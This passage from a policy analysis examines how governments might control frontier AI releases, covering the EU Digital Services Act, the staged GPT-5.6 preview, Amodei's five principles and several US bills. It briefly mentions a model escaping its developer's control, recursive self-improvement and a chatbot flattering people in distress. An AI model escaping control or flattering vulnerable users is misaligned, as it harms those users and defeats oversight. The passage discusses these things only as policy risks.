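This number makes little difference to models such as Astra, whose training almost certainly far exceeded the computing threshold. It could matter for a smaller model that thousands of companies build into their products because it is cheap. A fault in such a model could disrupt many businesses at once.

The other user count comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The Commission designates services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks four months after the Commission notifies it, and repeat the assessment every year. It must also pay for an annual independent audit, give vetted researchers access to data, and assess, before launch, any new function likely to have a critical effect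 on those risks.

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold. Late that year the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. A company owes the extra duties only after designation, even if its service has already passed the threshold.

Designation under the Digital Services Act would also be an awkward way to govern a model's release. The Act counts the users of a service, which leaves out people who use the same model through another company's product, and a new model does not start a new count. The risks the Act lists include illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children, so it is better suited to a chatbot that flatters people in distress than to one that can write software exploits.

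### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

The most direct government control of a staged release so far was not based on a statute. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking certain AI companies to submit new models for government review before public release. Submission was voluntary, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that the order ruled out mandatory licensing. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an unofficial copy of the order with a summary, lists classified benchmarks for AI models among its measures.

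On 24 June Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

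OpenAI began the limited preview two days later. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes the company's public statement, which describes the arrangement more mildly than Altman had. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, and did not mention approval. A government that only receives the names can object to a particular customer, but one that approves each customer also decides which companies get to use a better model before their competitors.

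OpenAI had expected the preview to last a couple of weeks. It opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, so the delay the government wanted lasted 13 days from the start of the preview.

Much less is known about the evidence. The two offices had reportedly asked for access to the model, and the concern was security. In its explanation, OpenAI did not name any test result that had led to the request or that would end the preview. It also wrote that it was still working with the administration on a framework for carrying out the order, so the government had restricted a release before settling the procedure for doing so.

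By September the framework existed, but the public could not read it. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocates asked Trump to publish it. Parts of such a framework may have to stay secret, since detailed tests of hacking or biological weapons could help attackers. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who reviews a model, what level of danger leads to a restriction, how long the review may last and how a company can appeal.

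OpenAI was formally free to refuse the government's request. But the government had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 less than two weeks earlier, and the model was still off the market when Altman spoke to his staff. Few companies would have risked refusing in those circumstances.

Judged by the five questions, the government acted quickly, before consumers had the model, and could in practice hold back a launch, which no state law in the table allows. But the trigger and the evidence were secret. Even if the officials had a sensible purpose, no rules bound them, and those who asked for the restriction could also decide when to lift it.

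Astra was released later and was better at hacking than the earlier model, yet its preview lasted only about a day. OpenAI's stronger safeguards may explain the shorter preview. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government applied the same standard to both models and Astra met it, or applied a different one to Astra.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 proposes a law to replace this kind of discretion. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, and Japan's Mynavi News describe its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

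1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks when it starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when it releases the model. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Authorities could block training, internal use or release through a defined procedure.
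3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

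The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without human involvement. If each model helps its developer build the next one faster, the gaps between models could shrink until people no longer had time to study any of them. A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days sets a minimum gap, so new models could take over the work of building their successors at most about four to six times a year. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

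The wait would not delay a release. A company could sell a new model to consumers on the day it finished training and testing, even while its researchers were still forbidden to use it to build the next one. Only the second and fifth principles would let a government hold a model back from the public.

Compared with existing state laws, the proposal would trigger duties earlier, require outside checks and create a power to block releases. Its weakest part is the evidence. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he suggests no values and leaves a qualified agency to set them. The agency would also have to define "much more capable", since a company could otherwise avoid the wait by describing each model as a small improvement.

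Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation.

Anthropic had recently proposed something milder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company had shared privately with members of Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above California's threshold for a catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal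 judge in Washington.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock, of the legal research organisation LawAI, argued that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever Amodei's essays propose. The essay is more recent than the draft, so Anthropic may have changed its position. A revised draft would be better evidence of its position than another essay, because legislators will vote on the text of a bill.

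### OpenAI's plan and the bills in Congress

Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan for limiting superintelligence, so they probably did not write it as a reply. According to Diario TI, the plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. Under the five questions, the companies would both supply the evidence and make the decision.

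OpenAI has asked for more than this elsewhere. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that in September the company supported California's auditing laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on capability. OpenAI published its detailed federal proposal in June. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy institute, found that the proposal explained how federal law would override state law far more fully than it defined danger thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models.

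Several bills would let the federal government stop a model, but they differ over who could do it and when.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's November essay | Authorities, through a defined procedure | Unacceptable risk, or capability that has outrun safety |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
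| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents that an AI system causes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause written into the law, then a new federal department | Training with at least 10²⁵ operations |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The Act would require audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments, and an emergency order under it could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. Such an order would need proof of imminent catastrophe, which may be hard to get because a model with a subtle fault might show no warning signs. The order also could not stop a release just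 because it was too fast for anyone to know whether the model was safe.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The order could prevent further damage, but only after the first disaster had begun.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the new department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Reckless violations could lead to up to 20 years in prison. During the pause, the bill would stop the current staged releases and, because it covers fine-tuning, even small updates that make an existing model safer.

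*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Representative Sam Liccardo proposes incentives instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would identify the industry's best safety practices for each kind of risk, and a company that met them would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. The standard would rise as the best companies improved, but if every company rushed its releases, the best practice might still be poor.

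None of these is law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would override state laws only where they are weaker, and would add audits for recursive self-improvement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but with about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

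AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. But some Republicans now support slowing it down, and in a September poll 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

### Who would control the regulator

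Critics with very different politics suspect that companies will shape any law in their own favour, a problem economists call regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set its pace. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on the conservative site Hot Air, claims that the likely auditors have close ties to Anthropic and its founders. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

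Most of these proposals exempt small companies, which weakens the worry about newcomers. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill applied only to developers of the largest models, and only if their yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. A start-up that builds on someone else's model would have no new duties. A company close to the threshold might still find the rules expensive, and established companies could shape technical standards to suit their own methods.

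The charge about auditors is a reason to set strict rules on their independence, such as California's, and to let public officials choose the auditor. Without audits, each company would judge itself. Capture can also produce a law that is too weak. Anthropic's draft bill would have made it hard for the government to block a model, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes critics who think even the proposals in the November essay would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

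A government that can approve a model customer by customer could also favour companies that support it or delay their competitors, and nobody could prove it without knowing the approval criteria. There is no public evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6. But Trump has taken a close interest in at least one AI company's affairs. Lau and colleagues report that in November he and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate its chief executive, and the board did so.

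Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who would regulate it. By Mynavi's account, authorities would have to follow a defined procedure before blocking a model, which partly addresses this complaint. Published thresholds, written reasons, a time limit and a right to appeal to a court would make favouritism harder. They would also slow the government down, so an emergency order might have to take effect at once and expire within weeks unless a judge renewed it.

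### Delay and foreign rivals

OpenAI objected to government-controlled previews because they keep the best tools from ordinary users, companies, foreign partners and people defending computer systems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concedes that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and that officials often know too little to weigh those benefits. A bad rule could delay a useful model for months without removing any danger.

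The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 during its preview, while some partners had the model throughout. That short wait was worthwhile if it revealed a serious fault, but not if nobody used the time for testing. A review with no time limit would hold up a release for much longer, because each added delay would look short when officials imposed it. It would help to give the reviewer a deadline and a duty to report the findings.

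Foreign competition is a harder problem. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a half of that lead, and several in a row could exceed it. But researchers could keep building the next model during a wait, on their own and with help from older models, so each wait would probably shorten the lead by much less than its full length.

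Amodei wants to protect America's lead over China by restricting exports of advanced chips and China's use of them in foreign data centres, and he supports three bills to do so. Mowshowitz considers the lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. Such controls can give the United States more time but don't guarantee it, and they don't affect Chinese models whose weights are already public.

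A government can also apply its release rules to foreign companies that sell to its citizens. The EU AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so European rules do not give Chinese companies an advantage over American ones in that market. Within the US, Google continued to release new models while Anthropic held back its own. A waiting period in federal law would apply to both, which would protect a careful company from a careless competitor.
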